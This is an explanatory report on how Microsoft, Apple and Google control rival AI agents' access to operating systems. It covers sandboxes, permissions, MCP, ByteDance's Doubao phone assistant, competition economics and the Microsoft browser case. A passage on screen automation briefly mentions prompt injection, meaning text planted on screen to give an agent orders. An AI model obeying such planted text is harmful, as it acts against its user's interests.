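# How operating system owners control which AI agents can act on personal computers

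## What an AI agent needs from an operating system

An operating system is the software that runs a computer and controls what other programs can access, including files, the screen and the keyboard. Microsoft owns Windows, Apple owns macOS for personal computers and iOS for phones, and Google controls Android. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in other programs for a user, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. To carry out these tasks, an agent needs access that the operating system can grant or withhold.

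Microsoft, Apple and Google now all offer their own agents (Copilot, Siri and Gemini, respectively). Other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell rival agents that run on the same machines. So the company that decides what a rival agent can access usually has its own agent to promote, and it also has to protect users from agents that misbehave. The same rules serve both purposes, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what the owner's motives are.

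### Moving a meeting

Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday afternoon, and the user tells an agent to sort it out. The agent has to read the email, check Friday in the calendar and send a reply. Even an errand this simple requires invocation, context, the ability to act, and computing resources. These four categories come from the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains a July 2026 order requiring Google to open Android to rival assistants.

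Invocation is how the user calls up the agent, such as with a key, a button or a spoken wake word. If the user has to leave the mail program, open the agent's window and paste in the message, the agent no longer saves much work. Some kinds of invocation also depend entirely on the operating system. For a wake word to work while the user is driving and the display is off, part of the device has to listen all the time, and an ordinary app cannot set that up itself.

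Context is the information the agent works from. Here that means the email and the calendar, and ideally whatever is on the screen, so that the agent can interpret "tell her yes" without further explanation.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) describes how this works. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. A separate layer of software intercepts the request, runs the appropriate program and passes the result back to the model as more text. An agent can therefore send a reply only if something on the computer accepts the request and has the authority to carry it out.

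Computing resources are the processor time and memory the agent uses, whether its model runs on the device or in a data centre. According to the Commission, running the model on the device shortens response times, allows offline use and improves privacy. Computing resources also include permission to keep working in the background. If the colleague answers two hours later with "could we do 3 o'clock instead?", the agent must still be running, or the system must wake it.

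A gap in any one of these four access points can prevent an agent from completing its task. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, similarly argues that on Android they determine whether an assistant can function effectively.

### Sandboxes and permissions

Most of what the agent needs belongs to other programs, and modern operating systems deliberately separate programs with a boundary called a sandbox.

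Google's *Application Sandbox* documentation describes how Android isolates apps. Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, separates two apps much as it would separate two people with accounts on the same machine. If one app tries to read another's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the kernel blocks it. To break out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel.

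Apple isolates iPhone apps in a similar way. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app has its own directory for its files and can access information elsewhere only through services that the system explicitly provides. Apps can likewise run in the background only through Apple's interfaces.

A permission is an exception to these limits that the user grants and can later withdraw. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* lists the kinds of data and the powers that require one. The list includes calendars, contacts and the microphone on both phones and Macs, as well as screen recording and keyboard monitoring on Macs. It doesn't include email that another app holds. In the meeting example, a rival agent on an iPhone can ask the user for access to Friday's appointments, but it has to get the colleague's message another way, for instance by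 signing in to the mail provider's servers on the user's behalf.

On a traditional desktop, a program that the user installed ran with the user's own authority. It could open the user's documents, read files that other programs had saved, simulate key presses and run all day. An agent on such a machine could move a meeting much as its user would, and the operating system's owner had little control over it. Phones isolated apps from the start. According to the developer site Cocoacasts, iOS has always run apps in sandboxes, while the Mac gained sandboxing only with the Mac App Store, which Apple announced in 2010.

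This history probably explains why the agents with the widest reach run on personal computers. Android Authority contrasts OpenClaw, an agent that users can give broad access to a whole machine, with Android's own scheme, which limits agents to the functions that apps and the system expose. The article acknowledges that OpenClaw's broader access is inherently riskier. Microsoft and Apple have since moved their desktop operating systems some way towards the phone model, so the difference is now one of degree.

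### Two ways to act

Once the agent knows that Friday is free, it still has to send the reply. It can operate the mail program through the screen, or it can use a command that the mail program provides.

Screen automation means operating a program as a person would. To answer an email, the agent takes a screenshot, finds the Reply button, clicks at its coordinates, types the text, takes another screenshot to check the result, and clicks Send. Screen automation is attractive because it needs nothing from the mail program's developer. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) credits it with broad compatibility, since an agent can in principle use any program that has a visible interface.

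In structured integration, the program offers defined commands, such as "send a message" or "create an event", which the agent calls directly instead of finding a button. Each command behaves the same way every time. But the developer has to build the commands first, and something has to connect them to the agent.

The most common connector is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. A program offers commands by running a small piece of software called a server. The agent can get a list of commands from the server, then send a request that names one and fills in the details, such as a calendar search for Friday between 1 and 5 pm. In the current version, which Model Context Protocol (2026) published in July, every request also identifies the program that sent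 it, and the server can pause a command to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. In the meeting task, this means the mail program can hold the reply until the user approves it.

Anthropic created MCP and in December 2025 gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a neutral host for open software. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported MCP by then. Monthly downloads of the developer kits rose from 97 million at that point to nearly half a billion by July 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of how many ordinary desktop programs offer useful commands, and a shared format does not determine which agents may send requests to which programs.

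Screen automation used to be clearly the weaker method, but that has changed quickly. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of realistic desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. The remaining problems are speed and cost. On a 50-task selection from OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 91.6% and took about two minutes per task, at $0.71 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same score in the same time for $0.11. On a harder set of long tasks, Astra needed 15 minutes and $7.39 per task to score 75%. A faster connection between the agent and the desktop made tasks take longer overall, because the agent often received its screenshot before the program had finished reacting. In one case the screenshot didn't show the "Save As" window, and the agent requested a new one 5.8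 seconds later.

Agents that work through the screen and agents that work through commands fail for different reasons. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%, although the command agent was faster, at 188 seconds per task against 456. The researchers then read 80 failures of each kind. Among the screen agent's failures, 61.3% came from losing track of the workflow, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping early, and the rest from not finding the right control. Among the command agent's failures, 93.8% occurred because a command was missing or did not work as described. When the researchers added the missing commands, the success rate rose to 69.3%. They used the tests' own checks to identify what was missing, so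 that figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate of performance in practice.

The models in that comparison are a generation old, and newer ones would surely do better on both sides. But a better model does not solve the problem of missing commands. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) observe in *A Decade in a Day* that most desktop applications have no general command interface, and that the interfaces that do exist often cover only a narrow part of what the program can do, such as importing and exporting files.

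Agents can also struggle with commands that do exist. Wu and colleagues gave the same agent the same job, a map of countries by GDP, in two releases of the mapping program QGIS. In the older release, the agent had to assemble the map from a long chain of poorly documented steps, and it failed after 33 turns. The newer release had a single command for the main step, and the agent finished in 11 turns. They tested fairly small models, which probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, how much rivals gain from being able to call an interface depends heavily on which commands it contains and how well its developer has described them.

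When text commands cover the whole job, the choice between commands and buttons hardly affects success. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software in which buttons and text commands performed exactly the same operations. On each of four sets of tasks, the same model's scores with the two methods were within four points of each other. The comparison isolates the effect of the method, though the tasks were unusual, such as navigating 3D scenes and picking out objects in video.

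A rival agent can fall back on using the screen. If the mail program has no "reply" command, or the agent may not call it, the agent can still click the button, though this is slower and more expensive. This fallback depends on the operating system's owner too, who decides whether the agent can record the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. It also exposes the agent to everything on display, including text that an attacker has planted there to give it orders (prompt injection).

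### The owner's three levers

An operating system owner can influence what a rival agent can do without banning it, for example by choosing which interfaces exist and who may call them. In *Ignite 2025* (2025), Microsoft announced a preview of agent connectors for Windows, which use MCP to link agents to apps and tools. Both Microsoft's own agents and other companies' agents can use them. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can search a user's files through the File Explorer connector.

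Operating system owners also decide which actions require the user's consent and how easy that consent is to give. On a Mac, for example, a program needs the user's permission to record the screen, and the user can inspect and revoke that permission in the system's settings. The wording of the warning, the number of steps and how often the question comes back all affect whether users agree, so two systems that require the same permission can have very different acceptance rates.

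Finally, operating system owners can choose which agent responds if the user changes nothing. Many newer Windows keyboards have a Copilot key that opens Microsoft's Copilot by default, though users can install a different agent.

An operating system owner can substitute one form of control for another. Even if it opens every interface, it can still steer users with tedious settings or a favourable default. The European Commission evidently anticipated this in its Android order, which also bars Google from adding unnecessary friction or reserving access for whichever assistant is the default.

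### Lock-in and protection

Critics argue that this control locks users into the operating system owner's agent. A rival agent is a worse product, however good its model, if the user cannot call it up with a button or if it cannot see the calendar or send a reply. Users will settle on the agent that works, and the owner decides which one does by granting or withholding this access.

Operating system owners argue that their control protects users. An agent that can read every message and send new ones can do serious harm if it is malicious, badly built or deceived by something it reads. Sandboxes and permissions exist to contain that harm, and the operating system's owner is best placed to enforce them.

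## Why an operating system's owner might shut out rival agents

The lock-in argument starts from the owner's control over interfaces, consent screens and defaults, and ends with users stuck on the owner's own agent. Five premises connect the two:

1. Agents need access that only the owner can grant.
2. The owner gains by refusing it.
3. Friction and presets change which agent people use.
4. People keep one device and one operating system, so rivals cannot go round the owner.
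5. An early lead lasts, because usage data and the agent's memory of its user build up over time.

### Access and the ways round it

On phones, the first premise is almost literally true. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Scott Morton (2026) describes Android features that worked only for Google's own services, such as the long press on the home button that opens an assistant. Users could still install a rival as an ordinary app, but Scott Morton expects such an app to fail because it cannot do the most useful things.

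Personal computers give rival agents more ways around the operating system owner's restrictions. Much office work now happens in a browser, and an agent built into a browser can act on any site where the user has signed in. Such an agent might move the meeting to Friday using two browser tabs, with no permission from Microsoft or Apple beyond what any browser gets.

An agent can also run on a rented machine in a data centre, where its provider picks the operating system, sets the permissions and keeps the agent working after the user shuts the laptop. The agent can reach online mail and calendars, but it cannot open a spreadsheet that exists only on the user's disk.

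Users can also give an agent access to everything, as people do with OpenClaw, and accept the added risk. Phones offer a cruder way to give agents access through accessibility services, which let people with disabilities operate a phone hands-free but can also read the screen and tap on an agent's behalf. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones whose agents worked this way. The study found that the agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones switched the permission off after the task, and others left it on.

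Owners can narrow most of these routes, since they write the rules for accessibility services and locally installed programs, and browsers run on their systems too. The exception is the rented machine, which is the best objection to the premise. But websites can also refuse agents. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its browser agent broke Amazon's terms by shopping for users. Perplexity replied that people have a right to use AI tools of their choice. So on a personal computer, the owner has exclusive control mainly over local files, desktop programs with no web version, and quick invocation, which is less than the premise suggests.

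### Doubao and the apps' veto

An operating system owner's permission may be of little use to an agent if apps refuse to work with it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, discovered this with its phone assistant, Doubao. On 1 December 2025 it launched the Nubia M153, a phone it developed with the manufacturer ZTE, which came with Doubao installed. China blocks Google, and each Chinese phone maker runs its own layer of services on Android's open-source code, so ZTE was in effect the operating system's owner. ZTE gave Doubao a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which manufacturers normally keep for their own system components. Lv and colleagues report that this allowed the assistant to read the screen and simulate the user's taps. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes the official demonstration video, in which Doubao compared prices across competing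 shopping apps and booked restaurants.

Apps began refusing ByteDance's assistant within two days. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, logged users out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of two large banks told users to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay also blocked it. WeChat's representatives denied taking any specific action and suggested that existing security controls had caused the logouts. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, and later limited its use in financial and gaming apps.

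In September 2026 ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant that respects app developers' refusals. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) describes a protocol that lets developers limit screen automation in their apps by page and by action. By 14 October, 151 apps had refused access to the assistant, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). Of these, 65 belong to Tencent's ecosystem and 23 to Alibaba's, and the rest include those of banks and the three largest telecom operators, as well as the AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. People can still use these apps by hand, though in late September some buyers of the new phone could not play Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, which warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant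 had not touched the game, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

Security explains some of the refusals. Banks could not tell the agent's taps from the customer's, Sacks writes, and one user found a bank balance visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. In *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, the Chinese reporter 吕 (2026) writes that the reasons vary by type of app. They include private messages on social networks, liability for mistaken orders in shopping apps, and cheating in games. For DeepSeek and Kimi the reason looks more like competition, since an outside agent could use their products to finish its own tasks. Tencent and Alibaba were also building products much like Doubao. *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报, reports that in June 2026 Tencent issued guidelines for connecting apps to WeChat's own AI agent, and the delivery company Meituan,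 the ride-hailing company Didi and the retailer JD.com announced that they would join.

The case partly supports the first premise, because most other phone makers declined to give ByteDance the deep access it wanted, which Caixin attributes to worries about both competition and data security. But it also shows that the operating system's owner is only one of several parties that can block an agent, and that the others can block the owner's own agent. Shortly before the Doubao launch, WeChat users reported that Tencent had apparently blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls, although Huawei makes both the phone and its operating system. App makers probably have less power to block agents on personal computers, where few programs are as hard to give up as WeChat is in China.

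### What refusal is worth to the owner

An operating system's owner may not gain by refusing access to rival agents. The single monopoly profit theory, an old argument in competition economics, holds that a company with a monopoly in one product gains nothing by also monopolising a second product that people use with it. A better agent makes the operating system more valuable, and the owner can collect that value by charging more for the system or by charging the agent's maker for access. Shutting out the better agent would reduce the value the owner could collect.

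Suppose 100 people use an operating system, and its owner cannot raise its price. A rival's agent is worth 12 a month to each user, and the owner's agent is worth 10. Either agent costs 2 a month per user to run.

If the owner has to give the rival equal access for free, the two compete on price. The owner can cut its price to 2 without losing money, which would leave each user 8 better off. The rival can give users the same gain at a price of 4, so it wins the users and earns 200, while the owner earns nothing.

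An owner that shuts the rival out can charge 10 for its own agent, the most anyone will pay, and earn 800. Users then pay exactly what the agent is worth to them, so they gain nothing.

If the owner is allowed to charge for access, it can charge the rival up to 10 per user. The rival sells at 12, spends 2 running the agent and pays the owner the other 10. The owner earns 1,000, 200 more than it would by excluding the rival.

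The table adds two cases. "Users gain" is what the agent is worth to users minus what they pay, and the total is what it is worth to them minus what it costs to run.

| Access for the rival | Agent people use | Price | Users gain | Owner earns | Rival earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and equal | Rival's | 4 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| None | Owner's | 10 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| For a fee of 10 | Rival's | 12 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
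| Free but degraded, so that the rival's agent is worth 7 | Owner's | 5 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 800 |
| For a fee of 3 | Rival's | 7 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |

The theory is right here in a limited sense. An owner that can charge any fee for access will let the better agent in, which makes the total as high as it can be, but users get none of it. A ban on access fees would move 800 to users, but it would also give the owner a reason to exclude the rival. Excluding the rival loses the owner 200 when fees are unlimited and gains it 800 when there are none.

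An owner under such a ban can still weaken a rival's agent without openly excluding it, by offering a slow interface or one that lacks a few commands. If that cuts the value of the rival's agent from 12 to 7, the owner can sell its own agent at 5 and earn 300. A reduction of 2 earns the owner nothing, because it only removes the rival's advantage. Each further reduction of 1 earns the owner 100, until the rival's agent is worth no more than it costs to run.

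This matters for the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that requires large digital platforms to give free access to operating system features, because regulators also have to check the quality of that access. A small fee would reduce the temptation. With a fee of 3, users and the owner are exactly as well off as in the degraded case, but users get the better agent and its maker still earns 200. Full exclusion would then bring the owner an extra 500 rather than 800.

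### When refusing pays anyway

Economists knew about this exception long before AI agents existed. Farrell and Weiser's *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* calls it Baxter's law, after William Baxter, the US official who settled the case that broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. When a regulator holds down a monopolist's price, the monopolist has a reason to make up the lost profit in a neighbouring market.

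Other exceptions arise when exclusion drives the rival out of the market. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, showed that a monopolist can sometimes profit by selling a second product only together with the first. Garcés, in *An Introduction to Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*, explains that the second market must have fixed costs of entry and imperfect competition. The monopolist can then take so many sales that the rival no longer covers its fixed costs and leaves. The market for AI agents meets both conditions. But OpenAI and Anthropic have so many customers elsewhere that losing access to one desktop system is unlikely to drive them out. A small company that makes only a desktop agent is much more vulnerable. In the example, it earns 200 a month with free access, so if development costs 150 a month, exclusion would force it to close.

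Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman's 2002 article on tying in evolving industries offers a motive that doesn't depend on profits from agents. The maker of a complementary product may later compete in the main product. Someone who does everything through an agent may stop caring whether the computer runs Windows or something else. An owner worried about this might refuse rival agents access even if doing so lost it money. The US government attributed a similar fear to Microsoft in the Netscape case.

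Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne described a related strategy, platform envelopment, in 2011. A platform enters a neighbouring market by bundling that market's product with its own and offering the bundle to its existing users. An operating system's owner does this when it builds in an agent at no extra charge. The bundle may well be cheaper to provide and easier to use, so envelopment can be good for users even as it hurts firms that sell only the added product.

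Network effects can also make it profitable to shut out rivals. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2024) models a monopolist that also sells a second product, one that improves as more people use it. If customers value the monopolist's first product at more than they pay for it, the monopolist can use that surplus to get them to accept a bundle of both. The bundle gives the second product a user base, and rivals' products get worse as their users leave. Tying can also spread the use of the first product, so its effect on welfare is ambiguous. When people use the two products together, as with an operating system and its agent, the mechanism fails under a total monopoly but works if users have an inferior alternative to the first product, which describes operating systems fairly well.

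Elhauge's *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* (2009) argued for abandoning the single monopoly profit theory. That goes a little too far for agents, because an operating system owner that can charge rivals for access still has less reason to refuse it. But charging can also reduce innovation. Farrell and Katz's *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (2000) found that a monopolist may take the profits that more efficient makers of a complementary product would otherwise earn, which weakens or destroys their reason to innovate. A rival that gives up its whole margin also has no profit left to fund its next version.

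### Recent work on platforms and agents

Most of the new theory concerns shops, social networks and online accounts, so only part of it applies to operating systems. *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that large platforms have little choice but to resist agents. It assumes a platform that makes its money by selling users' attention to advertisers, and an agent that skips the adverts. That fits Google, which had $264 billion of advertising revenue in 2024, much better than Apple, which mainly sells devices. The paper also predicts that platforms will have trouble detecting agents that operate the screen. But Doubao ran into blocks within two days, though it may have been unusually easy to detect because it ran on a single model of phone.

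Even a shop does not always lose when its customers use AI assistants. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform with three products of different quality and an assistant that picks whichever gives the user the most value for the price. In some conditions the platform's profit falls and users gain, in others both gain, and in one the platform gains while users lose. The assistant is assumed to be perfectly loyal to its user, but a real one that took commissions might not be.

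*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should decide whether an agent may act inside a user's account. In its model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest first and bargain over the gains afterwards. If the platform has a veto, the user and the provider invest too little, because the platform can demand a bigger share once they have invested. If the user decides, the provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm from a bad agent falls on other people. In the paper's simulations, both rules do worse than a third, under which the platform must admit any agent that passes set checks and can refuse the rest. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulations don't show how large the benefit would be. The rule also depends on checks that someone can verify.

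### Friction and presets

Small annoyances can hurt a rival as much as a bad interface. If extra confirmations bother a user as much as paying 5 more a month would, the value of the rival's agent drops from 12 to 7 in the example, and the owner earns 300 without withholding any commands. This favouritism is also easy to defend as product design. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of foreclosure in AI markets, cites work by the economist Massimo Motta showing that favouring one's own product can amount to foreclosure even when the company defends it that way.

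Figures from China are consistent with the idea that preinstalling an assistant increases its use. According to Caixin, the research firm QuestMobile counted 535 million users of the six biggest phone makers' built-in assistants in September 2025, compared with 287 million users of standalone AI apps. But the built-in assistants may also have more users because they are better or better connected to the phone. Measurements of Google's search defaults isolate the effect of presets more clearly.

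However, people do go out of their way for a product they clearly prefer. Even with its own keyboard key, Copilot has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Friction changes people's choices only when it outweighs the rival's advantage. In the example, a nuisance worth 3 a month would keep users from choosing a rival that is 2 better, but not one that is 10 better. Presets should matter most when agents are about equally good, or when people can't tell which is better until they have used both for a while.

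### One device, one system

Scott Morton's case for regulating phones relies heavily on what economists call single-homing: people generally carry one phone, so an agent that works badly on that phone has no other way to reach them. Her argument is weaker for computers. A person can install three agents on one laptop and use each for what it does best. Many people also have a phone and a computer whose operating systems come from different companies, such as an iPhone and a Windows PC. A rival agent that works on both offers something that neither Apple nor Microsoft has much reason to match.

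People could also switch operating systems more easily if agents did the work of moving. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the labour of switching, such as converting data and testing that everything still works, from obstacles that labour can't remove. Agents make that labour cheap. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues more broadly that agents can connect services their owners have kept apart, letting people use several at once. The supporting evidence comes from other platform markets, where lower switching costs tend to go with more switching and stronger competition, though some economists doubt that this always holds.

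This objection is circular, because an agent that moves someone from Windows to a Mac needs deep access to the Windows machine, and Microsoft decides whether it gets that access. The person would also still have to buy a new laptop. On computers, the premise holds mainly for people who need local programs and don't want to buy new hardware, which still includes a great many offices.

### Whether an early lead lasts

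Scott Morton fears that agents shut out of phones will lack the stream of tasks they need to improve, as Google's search rivals lacked queries. Google may learn from its users' interactions both in training its models and in deciding how they respond, and the market could tip before a competition case reached court. She acknowledges that competition in AI services is now arguably stronger than it was in search when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. The analogy is also imperfect because search engines depended on people to show which results were useful, whereas an agent's developers can also build practice tasks that a program checks automatically. Real use probably helps most with what such tasks miss, like knowing when a user would have wanted to be asked.

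The agent's memory of its user may be harder to replace. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that years of shared history make leaving harder, because the user has to teach a new agent everything again. The paper has no data to test this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* likewise lists context that users cannot export among the few durable kinds of lock-in.

Companies have already tried to lower this barrier. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March 2026 that Gemini could import memories, preferences and chat history from other AI apps. Anthropic's Claude has a similar feature, and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the process as a little copying and pasting. Both tools help users join the service that offers them. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) explains why a company that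 already has the users will not volunteer to help them leave. Imports get harder if the old service stops releasing the data it has stored.

Their model also gives a reason not to make memory too portable. A memory goes out of date unless the person keeps correcting it, and every new place that uses it exposes that person a little more. So wider sharing improves access now but reduces the supply of good memories later. This assumes that platforms use people's memories for various buyers. The effect should matter much less to someone who moves a memory from one personal agent to another and deletes the first copy.

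Developers can also become locked in to a platform. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) points out that an agent's value to its maker may depend on things the platform holds, including credentials, reputation and the record of which tasks the agent has received. Letting users export their data does not transfer any of these.

How long a lead lasts also depends on access to the user's data. A new agent that can read the past five years of a user's mail, calendar and files can work out a good deal about them on its first day, including who the colleague in the Friday meeting is, while an agent without that access has to ask the user.

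## Microsoft and the browser

The fullest record of an operating system's owner trying to shut out a rival comes from *United States v. Microsoft*, a case that the US government and a group of states brought in May 1998. The rival was Netscape, whose Navigator was the first widely popular commercial web browser. After a 76-day trial, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his *Findings of Fact* in November 1999, relying heavily on Microsoft's own emails. In 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven judges of the D.C. Circuit upheld his ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. They overturned some of his other rulings and cancelled the split, partly because he had given secret interviews to journalists.

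### Why a browser threatened Windows

In the late 1990s Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. Jackson attributed this dominance to what he called the applications barrier to entry. People want an operating system that runs plenty of programs, and developers write for the system that has the most users. Windows had over 70,000 programs and Apple's Mac had about 12,000. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its own system, OS/2 Warp. OS/2 Warp peaked at about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market, and IBM gave up the effort in 1996.

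Programs do much of their work by calling functions that the operating system provides, known as application programming interfaces, or APIs. These differ between systems, so moving a program from Windows to another system is slow and expensive. Navigator had its own APIs and ran on more than fifteen operating systems. A program written purely for Navigator would run on all of them unchanged, and someone who used only such programs could choose an operating system on price and quality. A browser could also spread among Windows users more easily than a rival operating system could, because they could install it without giving anything up. Netscape shipped Navigator with Java, a set of programming tools from Sun Microsystems that also let programs run on different operating systems.

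In May 1995 Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, warned his executives that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". The danger was not immediate. Windows 98 had nearly 10,000 APIs, while Navigator and Java together had fewer than 1,000, too few to support a program such as a full word processor.

Microsoft first tried to persuade Netscape to give up the idea. At a meeting in June 1995, it proposed that Netscape build on Microsoft's internet functions in Windows 95 and keep its own browser technology for other systems. Netscape needed technical information from Microsoft to make Navigator work well on Windows 95, and Microsoft's representatives indicated that how soon it got that information would depend on its answer. Netscape did not agree. It got the information only in October, after Windows 95 had gone on sale, and missed most of the Christmas selling season.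 Makers of rival agents fear similar treatment today, but this was not among the acts that the appeals court condemned.

### The campaign against Navigator

Microsoft's research showed that people tended to use whichever browser they came across first. Most got one with a new computer or from their internet provider. Downloading a browser was slow and intimidated beginners, and people used fewer than 2% of the CD-ROMs that companies mailed out in bulk. Microsoft therefore concentrated on PC makers and internet providers.

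Microsoft's Windows licence let PC makers add Navigator but not remove the icon for Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, or change the sequence of screens a buyer saw when first starting the machine. PC makers paid for customer support, and three calls could wipe out the profit on a computer. Two browser icons meant more calls from confused beginners, so many makers shipped only Internet Explorer.

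Compaq, the largest seller of Windows PCs, tried replacing the Internet Explorer icon with one for an internet service that used Navigator. On 31 May 1996 Microsoft threatened to terminate Compaq's Windows licence, and Compaq restored the icon in June. By January 1998, according to a Microsoft executive, Navigator shipped through only four of the 60 sales channels he tracked at the 15 major PC makers.

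Microsoft also changed Windows itself. From August 1996 it put code used only for browsing into the same files as code that Windows needed to run, so that deleting those files would cripple the computer. Windows 95 still had an option to uninstall the browser, but Windows 98 did not. James Allchin, a senior executive, had complained that Microsoft was merely copying Netscape and wrote that "we must leverage Windows more".

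Microsoft defended the integration as a technical improvement. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who testified for the government, wrote a program that removed web browsing from Windows 98, and the system ran slightly faster afterwards. Jackson found that mixing the code made Windows less secure, because a virus that got in through the browser could spread more easily to the rest of the system.

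Windows 98 let people make Navigator their default browser but still opened Internet Explorer in some situations, such as when they used the help system or went online from a file window. In 1995 another Microsoft executive, Brad Chase, wrote that running any other browser would be "a jolting experience".

Microsoft gave internet providers a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer and limiting the share of their customers who received another browser. The limit was usually 25%, but it was 15% for America Online (AOL), the most important provider. Microsoft had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest providers in North America. It also paid AOL for each subscriber who switched to Internet Explorer, even though AOL competed with Microsoft's own online service.

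Even Apple, which owned a competing operating system, gave in to pressure from Microsoft. In 1997 many people doubted that Apple would survive, and most Mac users who had an office suite used Microsoft's. Microsoft threatened to cancel the Mac version. That August Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default browser on the Mac, and Microsoft promised to keep updating its Mac office programs for at least five years.

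By Microsoft's own estimates, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. Counts of visits to websites that carried certain adverts put Navigator at 48% and Internet Explorer at 49% by August 1998. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, offered a survey in which Navigator's share held steady during 1997. Jackson gave it no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's managers relied on other figures.

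It is harder to establish how much of the shift came from Microsoft's tactics. Internet Explorer was free, and by late 1996 most people saw no difference in quality between it and Navigator. Jackson accepted that both facts helped. But he concluded that better quality could not explain the rise, because Internet Explorer's share had begun to climb quickly months before Microsoft released the first version to win many comparative reviews. His reasoning shows that Internet Explorer didn't win by being better, but not how much share an equally good, free, preinstalled browser would have gained without the contracts.

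### What the appeals court condemned

The D.C. Circuit judged each act separately. The government first had to show that an act harmed competition, not just Netscape. Microsoft could then offer a justification, and the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. Microsoft argued that Netscape could still reach users by other means, but the court held that closing off the cheap and effective ones was enough.

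| Lever | What Microsoft did | Its defence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC makers | Banned removing its icons or changing the start-up sequence | Copyright, and a consistent Windows | Unlawful |
| PC makers | Banned programs that automatically replaced the Windows desktop at start-up | Copyright | Lawful |
| Windows code | Mixed browser code into system files | General benefits of integration | Unlawful |
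| Windows code | Removed the option to uninstall the browser | General benefits of integration | Unlawful |
| Defaults | Opened Internet Explorer despite the user's choice | Some features needed functions that Navigator lacked | Not liable |
| Internet providers | Gave the browser away and paid for switching customers | An attractive offer is ordinary competition | Lawful |
| Internet providers | Traded desktop placement for near-exclusivity | Keeping developers focused on Windows | Unlawful |
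| Apple | Used its office programs to win the default on the Mac | The deal was part of a wider agreement | Unlawful |

On copyright, Microsoft claimed it could use its intellectual property however it wished. The court replied that this was no more correct than saying nobody can be liable for what they do with their own baseball bat.

Microsoft won on the default override, even though ignoring the user's choice seems worse than leaving a program off a list. It won because it named particular features and explained why each one needed Internet Explorer, and the government offered no rebuttal on appeal. The court dismissed its claims for mixing the code because Microsoft "neither specifies nor substantiates" the benefits. The decision suggests that an owner with a specific technical reason can win if the other side doesn't challenge it, but it doesn't establish that the override was necessary.

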